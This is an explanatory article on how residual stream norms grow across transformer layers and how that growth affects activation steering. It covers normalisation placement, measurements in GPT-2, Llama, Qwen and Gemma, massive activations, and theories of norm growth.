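# Growth of residual stream norms through transformer layers and what it means for interventions on activations

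## The residual stream, normalisation and edits to activations

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. That vector is the residual stream. In most trained models it grows as it passes through the layers, often becoming several times longer. This growth matters both to people who train models and to researchers who edit the vector while the model runs. In activation steering, researchers add, remove or rotate directions in the residual stream to change the generated text, for instance to make it more cheerful. They usually set the strength of an edit with a single number, and the same number changes a short vector proportionally more than a long one.

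### A running sum

The term "residual stream" comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A token's stream starts as its embedding, a vector the model learned for that token in training. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP sublayer, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Each sublayer computes a new vector from the current stream and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into scores for every possible next token.

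In the commonest design, which has the name pre-norm, one such step is

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(Norm(hₗ))

where hₗ is the stream before step l, Fₗ is the sublayer, and Norm is a normalisation layer, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the sublayer receives it. Writing out three steps shows why people call the stream a running sum:

h₃ = h₀ + F₀(Norm(h₀)) + F₁(Norm(h₁)) + F₂(Norm(h₂))

The final residual stream is the sum of the embedding h₀ and every sublayer's output. Elhage and colleagues describe the sublayers as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it, and note that what one sublayer writes stays there unless another deletes it by adding the negative of the old vector. They saw hints that some attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention sublayer) and some MLP neurons do this, but the architecture has no separate operation for erasing.

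### Length and direction

The norm of a vector is its ordinary Euclidean length. For a vector h with n coordinates x₁ to xₙ,

‖h‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

In this field, "norm" can mean a vector's length or a normalisation layer. From here on, lower-case "norm" means length.

Most current models normalise with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper version of the older LayerNorm. RMSNorm divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all of them and then multiplies it by a learned number gᵢ, the gain:

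RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n) = ‖h‖ / √n

LayerNorm does the same after first subtracting the mean of the coordinates, and it divides by their standard deviation.

Suppose a stream has four coordinates, h = (2, 4, −4, 8), and every gain is 1. The squares add up to 100, so the norm is 10 and the root mean square is 5. The sublayer receives h divided by 5, which is (0.4, 0.8, −0.8, 1.6). Doubling the stream to (4, 8, −8, 16) doubles the norm to 20 and the root mean square to 10, so the sublayer receives the same vector. Any other positive factor c cancels in the same way, since RMS(c·h) = c·RMS(h). Zhang and Sennrich call this re-scaling invariance. Geometrically, RMSNorm moves every vector to a sphere of radius √n before applying the gain. For a stream with n = 4,096 coordinates, the radius is 64.

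Two details qualify this slightly. Software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, as the documentation of the programming library PyTorch explains, so the invariance is not quite exact. The second detail, the gain, matters more. It starts at 1, and training changes it separately for each layer. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 language models from nine families and found that the gains grow with depth, most clearly in the normalisation before the MLP. A late sublayer can therefore receive a longer input than an early one. But each layer's gain is the same for every text, and it restores none of the norm that the division removed.

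So a sublayer in a pre-norm model receives only the direction of the stream. The stream still keeps its length, because the sublayer's output is added to hₗ rather than to the normalised copy. Suppose that a sublayer, or a researcher, adds (4, 0, 0, 0) to the two streams from the example. The shorter one becomes (6, 4, −4, 8), which is normalised to roughly (1.04, 0.70, −0.70, 1.39) for the next sublayer. The longer one becomes (8, 8, −8, 16), which is normalised to roughly (0.76, 0.76, −0.76, 1.51). The first normalised coordinate was 0.4 in both streams before the addition, so the same vector raised it by 0.64 in the shorter stream and by 0.36 in the longer one.

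Most of the difficulty with steering strengths follows from this arithmetic, which is easy to miss, partly because a common simplification hides it. Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their analysis because, up to a variable scaling, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. That was reasonable for their aim of analysing very small models. But the variable scaling is one divided by the root mean square of the stream, so it shrinks as the norm grows.

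### Where the normalisation sits

Designers have put the normalisation layer in several places, and the argument above depends on which one a model uses.

| Design | One step | What the sublayer reads | What the stream keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | hₗ₊₁ = Norm(hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)) | the stream as the previous normalisation left it | a sum that shrinks or stretches to standard size after every addition |
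| Pre-norm | hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(Norm(hₗ)) | a normalised copy | the plain running sum |
| Peri-norm | hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Norm(Fₗ(Norm(hₗ))) | a normalised copy | a running sum of outputs of standard size |
| Output only | hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Norm(Fₗ(hₗ)) | the stream itself, length included | a running sum of outputs of standard size |

The original transformer of 2017 was post-norm. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) credits GPT-2 with popularising pre-norm, and most later models kept it. Even *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), which argues for post-norm, describes pre-norm as the modern standard. The more recent name peri-norm comes from *Peri-LN*, in which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) coined "Peri-LN" from the Greek for "around". They were naming a design that several open models had already adopted without much explanation. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are the usual examples.

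Sources disagree about whether OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is peri-norm. Kim and colleagues classify it that way, and so does *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). Raschka says it normalises only after each sublayer, before the output is added to the residual stream, which is the arrangement in the last row of the table. If Raschka is right, doubling the stream in OLMo 2 changes what the sublayer receives, and the four-number example no longer applies as it stands.

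In post-norm transformers, normalisation acts on the residual stream itself, so the stream's norm cannot build up from one layer to the next, and discussions of norm growth are mostly about other designs. A few recent architectures have no single running sum. Srivastava and Kanan mention Hyper-Connections, which widens the stream into several parallel ones, so one would first have to decide which norm to measure.

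### Steering vectors and four kinds of edit

To steer a model, a researcher needs a direction that corresponds to some behaviour. The simplest method is to take the mean activation on examples that show the behaviour and subtract the mean on examples that do not. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this difference-in-means vector as a widely used estimator.

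In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, for example, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) filled a film-review template with either two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated". They recorded the residual stream above the adjective at a chosen layer, then subtracted its average over the negative reviews from its average over the positive ones. The resulting vector points from negative to positive sentiment. They also tried four other ways to find the direction, including a classifier trained to separate the two kinds of review. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the classifier and the difference in means gave nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical.

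A steering vector can be computed from a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added it to the residual stream at one layer. This changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. They chose the coefficient and the layer by trial and error.

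Addition, the edit they used, replaces h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient. Directional removal subtracts the activation's component along the direction of v, so the edited activation passed to later layers has no such component. Clamping, as *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) defines it, sets that component to a constant. Rotation turns the activation toward the direction of v while keeping its norm. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) calls this spherical steering.

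Tigges and colleagues used two of these edits, addition and removal, to study sentiment. Starting from an enthusiastic film review, they added increasingly large negative multiples of the sentiment direction, and the continuations became steadily more hostile while staying mostly coherent. They were wary of this experiment because a large enough addition takes the stream outside the range that the model normally produces. They also removed the direction to test whether the model needs it. On short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard dataset, removal eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at telling positive from negative.

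Adding a vector v to the residual stream also changes what later sublayers add to it. John Hewitt's undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why. The stream is a sum of sublayer outputs, so v stays in the sum, but every sublayer after the edit receives a different input, and both the MLP and the normalisation respond to that input non-linearly. Nobody can work out the resulting changes from v alone. Hewitt concludes that additive edits have to be justified by experiments and not by the architecture, which seems right.

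### Three practical questions

Researchers conventionally report coefficients in raw activation units, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes. The four-number example shows why these units are a poor way to compare the strength of edits at different layers. The same paper sets the length of the added vector to a fixed fraction of the stream's norm. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, keeps the raw coefficient but reports the fraction next to it. Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, clamped features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and measured strength in multiples of each feature's maximum activity on a reference dataset. Interesting effects usually required values outside the observed range, and at about a hundred times the maximum the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. None of these conventions guarantees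 that edits of equal stated strength change behaviour equally.

The four edits change the length and direction of the stream in different ways, so the choice between them matters. Aparin and Gaintseva object to plain addition because one coefficient controls both length and direction. When the same vector is added at two tokens, their activations can end up pointing toward the concept to quite different degrees, depending on each activation's original length and direction.

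To compare depths between models, Raj uses fractional depth, which is the layer's index divided by the index of the last layer, counting from zero. Layer 16 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 14 of the 28 in Qwen2.5 7B are both at about 0.52. When Tigges and colleagues swapped the sentiment component of one text for that of another, they got the best results on new reviews near the middle of the model. They speculated that models form abstract concepts there. Turner and colleagues also recommend the middle layers in general, but when they tried a vector for the topic of weddings at each layer of GPT-2 XL, the effect was strongest at layer 6 of 48, a fractional depth of about 0.13, and declined at later layers.

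The method adds each vector at the same layer it was taken from, so the norms of both the vector and the residual stream can change from one point on the curve to the next. That alone may account for some of the rise and fall, though topics may also be represented in earlier layers than sentiment.

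## How norms change with depth in trained models

The first systematic measurements date from 2023, when two researchers studied GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI. They recorded the norm of the residual stream at every layer for every token except the first, using dozens of strings that GPT-4 wrote to resemble GPT-2's training text and a few that they wrote themselves. From layer 5 to layer 41, the norms grew roughly exponentially, by a factor of about 1.045 per layer.

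Growth of 4.5% per layer compounds, so the 36 steps from layer 5 to layer 41 multiply the norm by 1.045³⁶, or about 4.9. If each layer had instead added 4.5% of the norm at layer 5, the factor would have been 2.6. The norm grew much faster before layer 5.

The two researchers then repeated the analysis on other open models. Most had long stretches of steady exponential growth. In the smallest ones, GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2, the growth rate itself rose with depth. The typical size of a coordinate in GPT-2 small grew from about 2 to nearly 16 over 12 layers. In some models from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, norms fell in the later layers. This surprised the researchers, because a sublayer that receives only the stream's direction cannot easily compute how long a vector it must write to cancel an earlier one.

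### Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Residual stream norms can grow far more in newer models than in GPT-2 XL. The most useful figures come from *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026), a study of how models represent spans of time from one day to 500 years. Gupta and Shenk gave seven models prompts that differed only in the time span mentioned, and averaged the last-token norm across prompts. The final column below, which is not from the paper, gives the constant rate that would produce the same total growth.

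| Model | Layers | Norm after first layer | Norm after last layer | Total growth | Equivalent rate per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 15.7 | 3,015.6 | 192× | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 7.5 | 670.2 | 90× | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 10.5 | 1,452.6 | 139× | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 16.7 | 1,887.4 | 113× | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.7 | 93.1 | 136× | 17% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 89.9 | 423.9 | 5× | 6% |
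| Pythia-12B | 36 | 85.8 | 585.1 | 7× | 6% |

Gupta and Shenk divide these models into two groups. Norms grow with depth by a factor of roughly 90 to 190 in one group and 5 to 7 in the other. Size does not explain the split, since norms grow the most in the smallest Qwen3 model and the least in the next smallest. Gupta and Shenk attribute the split to architecture, which is plausible, though three of the four families are represented by only one model each.

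Much of the contrast comes from the stream's starting norm. Llama-3.1-8B ends at 93.1, about where Gemma 2 2B begins. A growth factor measured from the first layer therefore depends heavily on the norm there, so the actual norms are more informative. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models do arithmetic, found a similar difference in scale. At each of the five layers it examined, the norm was 4.8 to 20.1 times larger in Pythia and GPT-J, another EleutherAI model, than in Llama. Llama's norm grew 8.8-fold across those layers, compared with 3.7-fold for Pythia and 3.1-fold for GPT-J. The study left out the final layers, so none of these factors covers the whole model.

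The choice of layers can greatly change the measured growth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives growth of 4.4 times for Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 times for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 139 and 5 in the table. These figures don't conflict, because the paper's per-layer factors of 1.326 and 1.077 would produce its totals in only five or six layers.

### Is the growth exponential?

Papers on steering often describe norm growth as exponential, which strictly means that each layer multiplies the norm by the same factor. GPT-2 XL comes close to this for most of its depth, but the term is often too strong for other models.

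Two papers describe norm growth in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differently. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, write that the model's activation norm "grows exponentially across layers", although they later say only that norms tend to grow. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, found that the norm grows rapidly in the early layers, is stable in the middle, and rises steeply near the output. The profile was much the same for both of the contrasting sets of prompts they used. Because the middle is flat, this growth is not exponential, even if the norm ends much higher than it starts.

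When norms jump early, plateau and then rise late, two neighbouring layers in the middle may have nearly equal norms, while two near either end differ a lot. This matters when choosing a layer to edit, because an average rate per layer, like those in the table above, would overstate the change in the middle and understate it near the ends.

Gupta and Shenk's figures do not establish the shape of norm growth in the newer models. They report a rank correlation between norm and depth of exactly 1.00 in Llama and all four Qwen3 models. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so it equals 1 for any curve that always rises, whether straight, exponential or full of sudden jumps. The values for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-12B are 0.99 and 0.96. Gupta and Shenk call the growth monotone in every model, but that cannot be quite right for these two, because a norm that rose at every layer would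 give exactly 1. Pythia's lower value fits the declines that the 2023 measurements found in some EleutherAI models.

*Intrinsic Structure* offers some evidence that norms grow exponentially, at least locally. It fits a linear model of how activations change from one layer to the next, and includes the logarithm of the norm among the predicted quantities. The fitted model then contains a component that grows by a constant factor per layer. This factor was 1.137 for GPT-2 small, 1.107 for Gemma 2 2B and 1.291 for Qwen3-8B-Base, within a few percent of the directly measured growth factors of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326.

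A steady growth rate over a few layers doesn't show that the rate holds across the rest of the model, since almost any smooth curve looks exponential over a short enough stretch. If Qwen3-8B's norm grew by a factor of 1.326 at each of its 35 steps, it would increase about 19,000-fold, but Gupta and Shenk measured a 139-fold increase. The prompts differ, and one paper used the base model, but neither difference is likely to explain such a large gap, so the rate must fall substantially somewhere in the model. For Gemma 2 2B, the same extrapolation gives a 6.4-fold increase, compared with a measured 4.7-fold, so a constant rate is a much better approximation there.

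Some papers plot variance instead of norm, which can also cause confusion. Kim and colleagues report that the variance of a pre-norm stream grows linearly with depth before training and exponentially after it. When the coordinates average to zero, variance is proportional to the square of the norm. If the norm grows by 4.5% per layer, the variance therefore grows by 9.2%, and if the variance grows linearly, the norm grows only as the square root of depth.

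### Spread within a layer

Papers that describe residual stream norms as nearly constant are usually comparing different inputs at the same layer, which is consistent with norms growing from layer to layer. The standard measure of this spread is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a layer's norms average 50 with a standard deviation of 2, the coefficient is 4%.

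Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured this coefficient at each layer of eight models. They used the last token of each of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The ranges below give the lowest and highest values within each group of layers.

| Model | Layers 0–2 | Layer 3 onwards |
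|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2–13.4% | 1.7–8.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.4–12.3% | 3.5–8.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 10.8–16.5% | 2.1–8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1–4.3% | 1.8–3.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.8–11.5% | 5.4–12.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.6–2.9% | 2.2–14.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.1–8.4% | 0.5–7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.4–2.9% | 1.7–4.4% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the norm varies between prompts by at most about 8% of its mean at any layer from the fourth onwards, but it grows 136-fold from the first layer to the last. Researchers can therefore often treat the norm as constant when steering at one fixed layer, but not when comparing layers.

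Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found even tighter clustering. Across seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the standard deviation of the norms was between 2.3% and 3.6% of the mean, averaged over layers. Guda connects this to the fact that when a vector has many coordinates that vary independently, the random differences largely cancel in the sum of squares, so the norms of such vectors stay close to their average. For a stream with 4,096 coordinates, independent normally distributed values would give a spread of about 1.1%. The instruction-tuned Llama 8B had a spread of 3.2%, nearly three times as much, so the analogy is useful but loose.

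Guda also attributes the clustering to normalisation layers constraining the norm of the stream. This is doubtful in a pre-norm model, which normalises only the copy of the stream passed to each sublayer. If normalisation constrained the stream itself, its norm would not grow across layers.

These small percentages also come from fairly uniform prompts. Guda used 40 prompts that each called for a one-token answer. Dalili and colleagues used more, but all were questions followed by answers, and they measured only the last token. By contrast, the older *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that norms grow with depth and have large standard deviations at each layer, with extreme growth in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Dang and Ngo likewise describe high variance in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although Dalili and colleagues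 found a coefficient below 5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Different prompts may explain part of this, but very large standard deviations more likely arise because the average includes a few tokens unlike all the others.

### The first token and massive activations

In the 2023 measurements of GPT-2 XL, the researchers left the first token out of their averages because its norm behaved so differently. It rose sharply in the early layers, stayed far above the norms of other tokens through the middle layers, and shrank from about layer 35. Padding tokens, which fill out short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, showed a similar pattern.

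Such norms usually involve massive activations, a few coordinates with very large values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) quotes the usual definition, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024. It counts a coordinate as massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median in the same layer. Smaller models show the same pattern at lower values, so McClendon and colleagues instead take the largest coordinate at the affected token.

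That token is typically an attention sink. An attention head's weights must add up to one, even when no token is worth attending to. The surplus tends to go to a token with little content, often the first, because every later token can attend to it. McClendon and colleagues found that the sink's position varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The coordinates involved also varied, and three versions of Pythia-410m had no overlap in their three largest sink coordinates. Within a single trained model, the top three coordinates were the same across ten unrelated passages.

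How much the first token's norm exceeds that of ordinary tokens depends heavily on the model. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports the first token's peak norm as a ratio, probably to the norm of ordinary tokens.

| Model | Peak ratio for the first token | Layer of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 203 | 2 |
| Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | 10 to 42 | 3 to 9 |
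| Gemma 3 12B | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 27B | 3.4 to 5.7 | 7 to 22 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.5 | 1 |

In an untrained copy of Gemma 3 4B the ratio was 1.00, so the effect develops during training.

When norms are averaged over tokens, one token with a very large norm can hide growth in the others. Suppose that at layer 2 of a 20-token prompt, the first token has a norm of 310 and each of the others has a norm of 1. The mean is (310 + 19) / 20, or about 16.5, which is far from the norm of every token, while the median is 1. Now suppose that by layer 20 the other tokens have grown to 10 and the first token has stayed at 310. The mean is then (310 + 190) / 20 = 25. It has grown only about 1.5 times while the norms of the other 19 tokens have grown tenfold, so a plot of the mean would look like a plateau.

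Longer texts reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 512 tokens, the mean norm at layer 2 is about 1.6, still 60% too high. The standard deviation is more than eight times the mean, even though 511 of the 512 norms are identical. If the 2024 comparison of LayerNorm and RMSNorm pooled all tokens, this could explain much of the spread it reports.

Tokens with large norms can seriously affect published conclusions. Gahtan and colleagues score how similar a model's residual stream is at different depths and compare the score with a mathematical reference value. When they averaged all tokens together, Gemma 3 12B was the only one of 16 models to score above the reference, by 17%. When they rescaled every token to the same norm before averaging, its score fell to 34% below the reference, alongside the other models. The apparent peculiarity of Gemma's layers came largely from the weight given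 to the tokens with the largest norms.

Massive activations can also make a layer look more uniform than it is. Guda points out that they stay roughly constant across inputs, so they add length but little variation. Suppose two activations share a fixed component of length 100 and also have input-dependent components, orthogonal to the fixed one, of lengths 10 and 14. Their total norms are about 100.5 and 101.0, a difference of half a percent, even though the second input-dependent component is 40% longer than the first. A small coefficient of variation at a sink token is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the activation has a constant size.

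A sink token's norm can come from several large coordinates rather than almost entirely from one. When McClendon and colleagues removed the largest coordinate, the token's root mean square fell by only about 5%, because several others were also large. They recommend distinguishing the size of the largest coordinate, its ratio to the median coordinate, and the root mean square of the whole token. During training, the ratio can rise while the largest coordinate shrinks, because the median shrinks faster. The norm of the whole token is the relevant quantity for comparing edits.

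### How to measure a norm profile

The simplest precaution is to leave out the first token and any padding, then report the median norm of the remaining tokens at each layer. The median also protects against rare sinks elsewhere in the text, but it would not be enough on its own if padding made up more than half of a batch. Plotting the norm separately for each position is a good check, since any remaining sink will appear as a line far above the others.

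Using only the second token is a poor substitute for leaving out the first, because a single position near the start of a text has its own peculiarities. Gahtan and colleagues tried this as a control on Qwen3.5-9B, whose first token has only 3.4 times the usual norm. It changed the distance below the reference from 41% to 16%, whereas rescaling all tokens to the same norm changed it only to 44%.

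For steering, norms are best measured on the tokens that the edit will change. If a researcher adds a vector at every generated token, the norms of generated tokens matter more than those of the prompt. Last-token measurements like those of Gupta and Shenk avoid the first-token problem in any prompt longer than one token, but they may not represent the norms in the middle of a long answer.

A useful report gives the norm at each layer, the prompts used, and the point in the layer where the norm was measured. A total growth factor is not enough, as the figures of 4.4 and 139 for Qwen3-8B show. The report should also give the spread within each layer alongside the median, because the median represents all inputs well only when the spread is small.

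Norm growth affects measurements of geometry as well as steering. Gupta and Shenk used distances between activations to find the depth at which activations for different time spans had the most geometric structure. These distances grow with the norms, and in raw units the measure rose towards the late layers. After they divided by the mean norm, it peaked between about 10% and 25% of the way through the model and fell almost to zero by the output. They concluded that the late rise was an artefact of the growing norm.

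## Why the norm grows, and in which architectures

Adding many vectors together tends to produce a long one, so some growth needs no special explanation. Leave out the embedding and write u₁, u₂ and so on for the L updates that the sublayers add to the stream. The squared norm of their sum is

‖h‖² = ‖u₁‖² + … + ‖u_L‖² + 2 × (the sum of uᵢ·uⱼ over all pairs)

The dot product uᵢ·uⱼ is positive when two updates point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they oppose each other. Independent updates in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so the last part nearly vanishes. If every update has length c, then ‖h‖² = Lc² and

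‖h‖ = c√L

Four times as many updates double the norm. If all the updates pointed the same way, the norm would instead be cL.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) attributes norm growth to pre-norm blocks repeatedly adding to the residual stream without normalising the stream itself. This allows growth but doesn't guarantee it, because an update that points against the stream can reduce its norm, as in the late layers of some EleutherAI models.

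GPT-2 XL fits neither formula. Between layers 5 and 41, square-root growth would multiply the norm by 2.9 and linear growth by 8.2. The measured factor of 4.9 lies between the two and isn't conclusive by itself, but the growth rates per layer are. Over these layers, square-root growth would slow from about 10% per layer to about 1%, and linear growth from 20% to 2.5%, whereas the measured rate stayed near 4.5%.

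In some newer models, the total growth in norm is enough to show that some later updates must be much longer than the early ones. If no layer's update were longer than the norm after the first layer, the final norm of a 32-layer model could be at most 32 times that norm, even if every update pointed the same way. Gupta and Shenk measured a factor of 136 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and 139 in Qwen3-8B, which has 36.

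### What exponential growth requires

Suppose the norm grows by a factor g at each layer. Let r be the length of the layer's update divided by the norm of the stream, and θ the angle between them. Then

g² = 1 + r² + 2r cos θ

For the norm to grow by a factor of g = 1.045 per layer, an update at right angles to the stream must be about 30% as long as the stream, while an update pointing along it need only be 4.5% as long. If the angle and g stay the same, this ratio r must also stay the same, so the updates must lengthen in proportion to the stream. "Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass" (2023) reports that updates at right angles would have produced far less growth than was measured in GPT-2 XL. The real updates must therefore point partly along the existing stream.

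In a real pre-norm model, normalisation prevents a sublayer's updates from growing simply because the stream does, so something else must make the later updates longer. Without normalisation, this proportionality would be easy to explain, since a linear sublayer that received a stream twice as long would write an update twice as long. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified model of this kind in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*. Each update is a random matrix applied to the stream itself, and their upper bound on the variance grows exponentially with depth. They describe the model as an abstract proxy and not a faithful account of a transformer.

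### Larger weights or hidden information

The two researchers considered two explanations for the growth. The first is that training gives the later layers weights or gains that produce outputs with larger norms. The second is that the direction of the stream carries some property, such as the number of features present, that normalisation preserves and that leads to outputs with larger norms.

Their illustration of the second explanation uses two inputs of length 1, ½(−1, 1, −1, 1) and ½(−1, 1, 1, 1). A small layer has one unit that responds to the alternating pattern and another that responds to the third coordinate minus the first. With large weights and a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the first input gives about (1, 0.5) and the second about (1, 1). These outputs have lengths of 1.12 and 1.41, even though normalisation would leave the two inputs equal in length.

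The test of the first explanation on attention used the matrices that turn a head's input into its output. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, indicates how much it lengthens a typical random vector. Across the 25 heads in each GPT-2 XL layer, this norm rose with depth at about the same rate as the length of the real attention outputs. That supports built-in growth, but the sizes differed. Applying all the heads' matrices to a random vector and adding the results gave a total about five times as long as the real output. Some of this gap may arise because the calculation ignored which tokens the heads attend to. The length of the real attention outputs also fell below the exponential trend from about layer 30.

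In a test of the MLPs, every layer received normalised random vectors. These inputs carried no information about depth, yet the output norms grew at the expected rate from layer 30 to layer 43. This is better evidence for built-in growth, at least over those 14 layers. None of the MLP's weight matrices grew at that rate, but the share of active neurons did between layers 5 and about 20, even for random inputs. So the later MLPs may write longer vectors partly because more of their neurons are active, not because their weights are larger.

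The random inputs also activated about four times as many neurons as real inputs and produced outputs with larger norms. An input's direction therefore affects the norm of the output, as the second explanation requires. The tests make built-in growth likely for much of GPT-2 XL but don't rule out a contribution from the second mechanism.

They also can't separate the weights from the gains, because the software merged each gain into the neighbouring matrix before the measurements. The distinction matters because training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The researchers first took exponentially growing weights as a sign that the growth must be useful enough to outweigh this penalty. They later added that many training programs exempt the gains from weight decay. A model could therefore lengthen its outputs through the gains without penalty.

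### Overwriting instead of erasing

Their favoured explanation is that training produces this growth because it reduces the influence of old information. A sublayer cannot easily compute how much to subtract to erase an earlier vector, so it is easier to write new vectors with slightly larger norms. In GPT-2 XL, a vector of fixed length written at layer 5 would shrink to about a fifth of its original size relative to the residual stream by layer 41.

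The exceptions fit this account fairly well. The first token cannot attend to any other token, so when every text opens with the same special token, the residual stream at that position is always the same. A sublayer could then learn exactly how much to subtract, and the norm at that position does fall in the late layers.

But erasing is probably easier elsewhere than this account implies. Dalili and colleagues found that norms vary little within most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so a sublayer could learn to subtract the right amount for a stream of average norm. If a stream's norm were 8% above average, about 7% of the unwanted component would remain. The sublayer could therefore still erase most of the component, which leaves the overwriting hypothesis plausible but unproven.

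### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) present the best-known theory of norm growth in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. They argue that this growth makes nearly half the layers of modern models less effective than they should be. (They are a different group from the Sun and colleagues who defined massive activations.) They assume that activations and weights are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, and that attention spreads almost evenly over the tokens. From these assumptions they conclude that the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Linear growth in variance corresponds to the square-root baseline for the norm.

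The upper bound is much looser than it sounds. Their derivation gives, apart from constant factors,

σ²ₗ₊₁ = σ²ₗ(1 + 1/σₗ) = σ²ₗ + σₗ

where σₗ is the standard deviation of the coordinates at layer l. Since (σ + ½)² = σ² + σ + ¼, each layer adds slightly less than ½ to σ. The norm therefore grows linearly and the variance quadratically. The exponential bound appears only when every σₗ in the growth factor gives way to the smallest one, σ₁. Starting from σ₁ = 1, the bound after 31 steps is 2³¹, about two billion, but the recursion itself gives a variance of about 250.

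Even linear growth requires the updates to be correlated with the stream, which fits poorly with the assumption of independence. So the theory allows exponential growth but doesn't explain it. Sun and colleagues call the growth exponential in their abstract but sub-exponential in the lemma.

Their argument about late layers starts from how a layer's output responds to a small change in its input. In a pre-norm layer, the residual stream passes the change on unaltered, and the sublayer adds a response that normalisation divides by σ. As σ grows, this added response shrinks and the layer comes closer to an identity map, which returns its input unchanged. Heatmaps of these responses in Llama 2 7B approach that pattern in the late layers.

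This argument assumes that sublayer outputs don't grow with depth. If they grow as fast as the stream, as they roughly do over much of GPT-2 XL, the growth in the numerator can offset the growth in σ. Steady exponential growth then keeps each layer's relative contribution constant. Under the square-root baseline, the l-th update is only 1/√l as long as the stream, so later layers contribute relatively less. Norm growth alone is therefore a poor measure of how much the late layers contribute.

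Layer-removal experiments give more direct evidence. Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th often made little difference. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, removing late layers did the most damage, though they tested it on a different benchmark. They also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where normalisation was applied. Most layers after the first were dispensable in the pre-norm model, while the late layers were critical in the post-norm one. This controlled comparison is good evidence that the placement of normalisation matters, but a small accuracy loss on one test doesn't show what a layer does.

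Muhtar and colleagues trained pre-norm models with 12 to 32 layers and found that the variance at the last layer was higher in deeper models. They counted a layer as effective if replacing it with its best linear approximation raised the loss by more than 10%. By the counts in their table, all 12 layers of the shallowest model were effective, compared with 18 of the 32 in the deepest. (The shares given in their text, 0.75 and 0.53, don't match those counts but also fall with depth.) The extra depth was inefficient, but the deepest model still had more effective layers and predicted text better.

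They also found lower variance with stronger weight decay, longer training texts, attention heads that share keys and values, and mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs. So two pre-norm models of the same depth can have quite different norm profiles.

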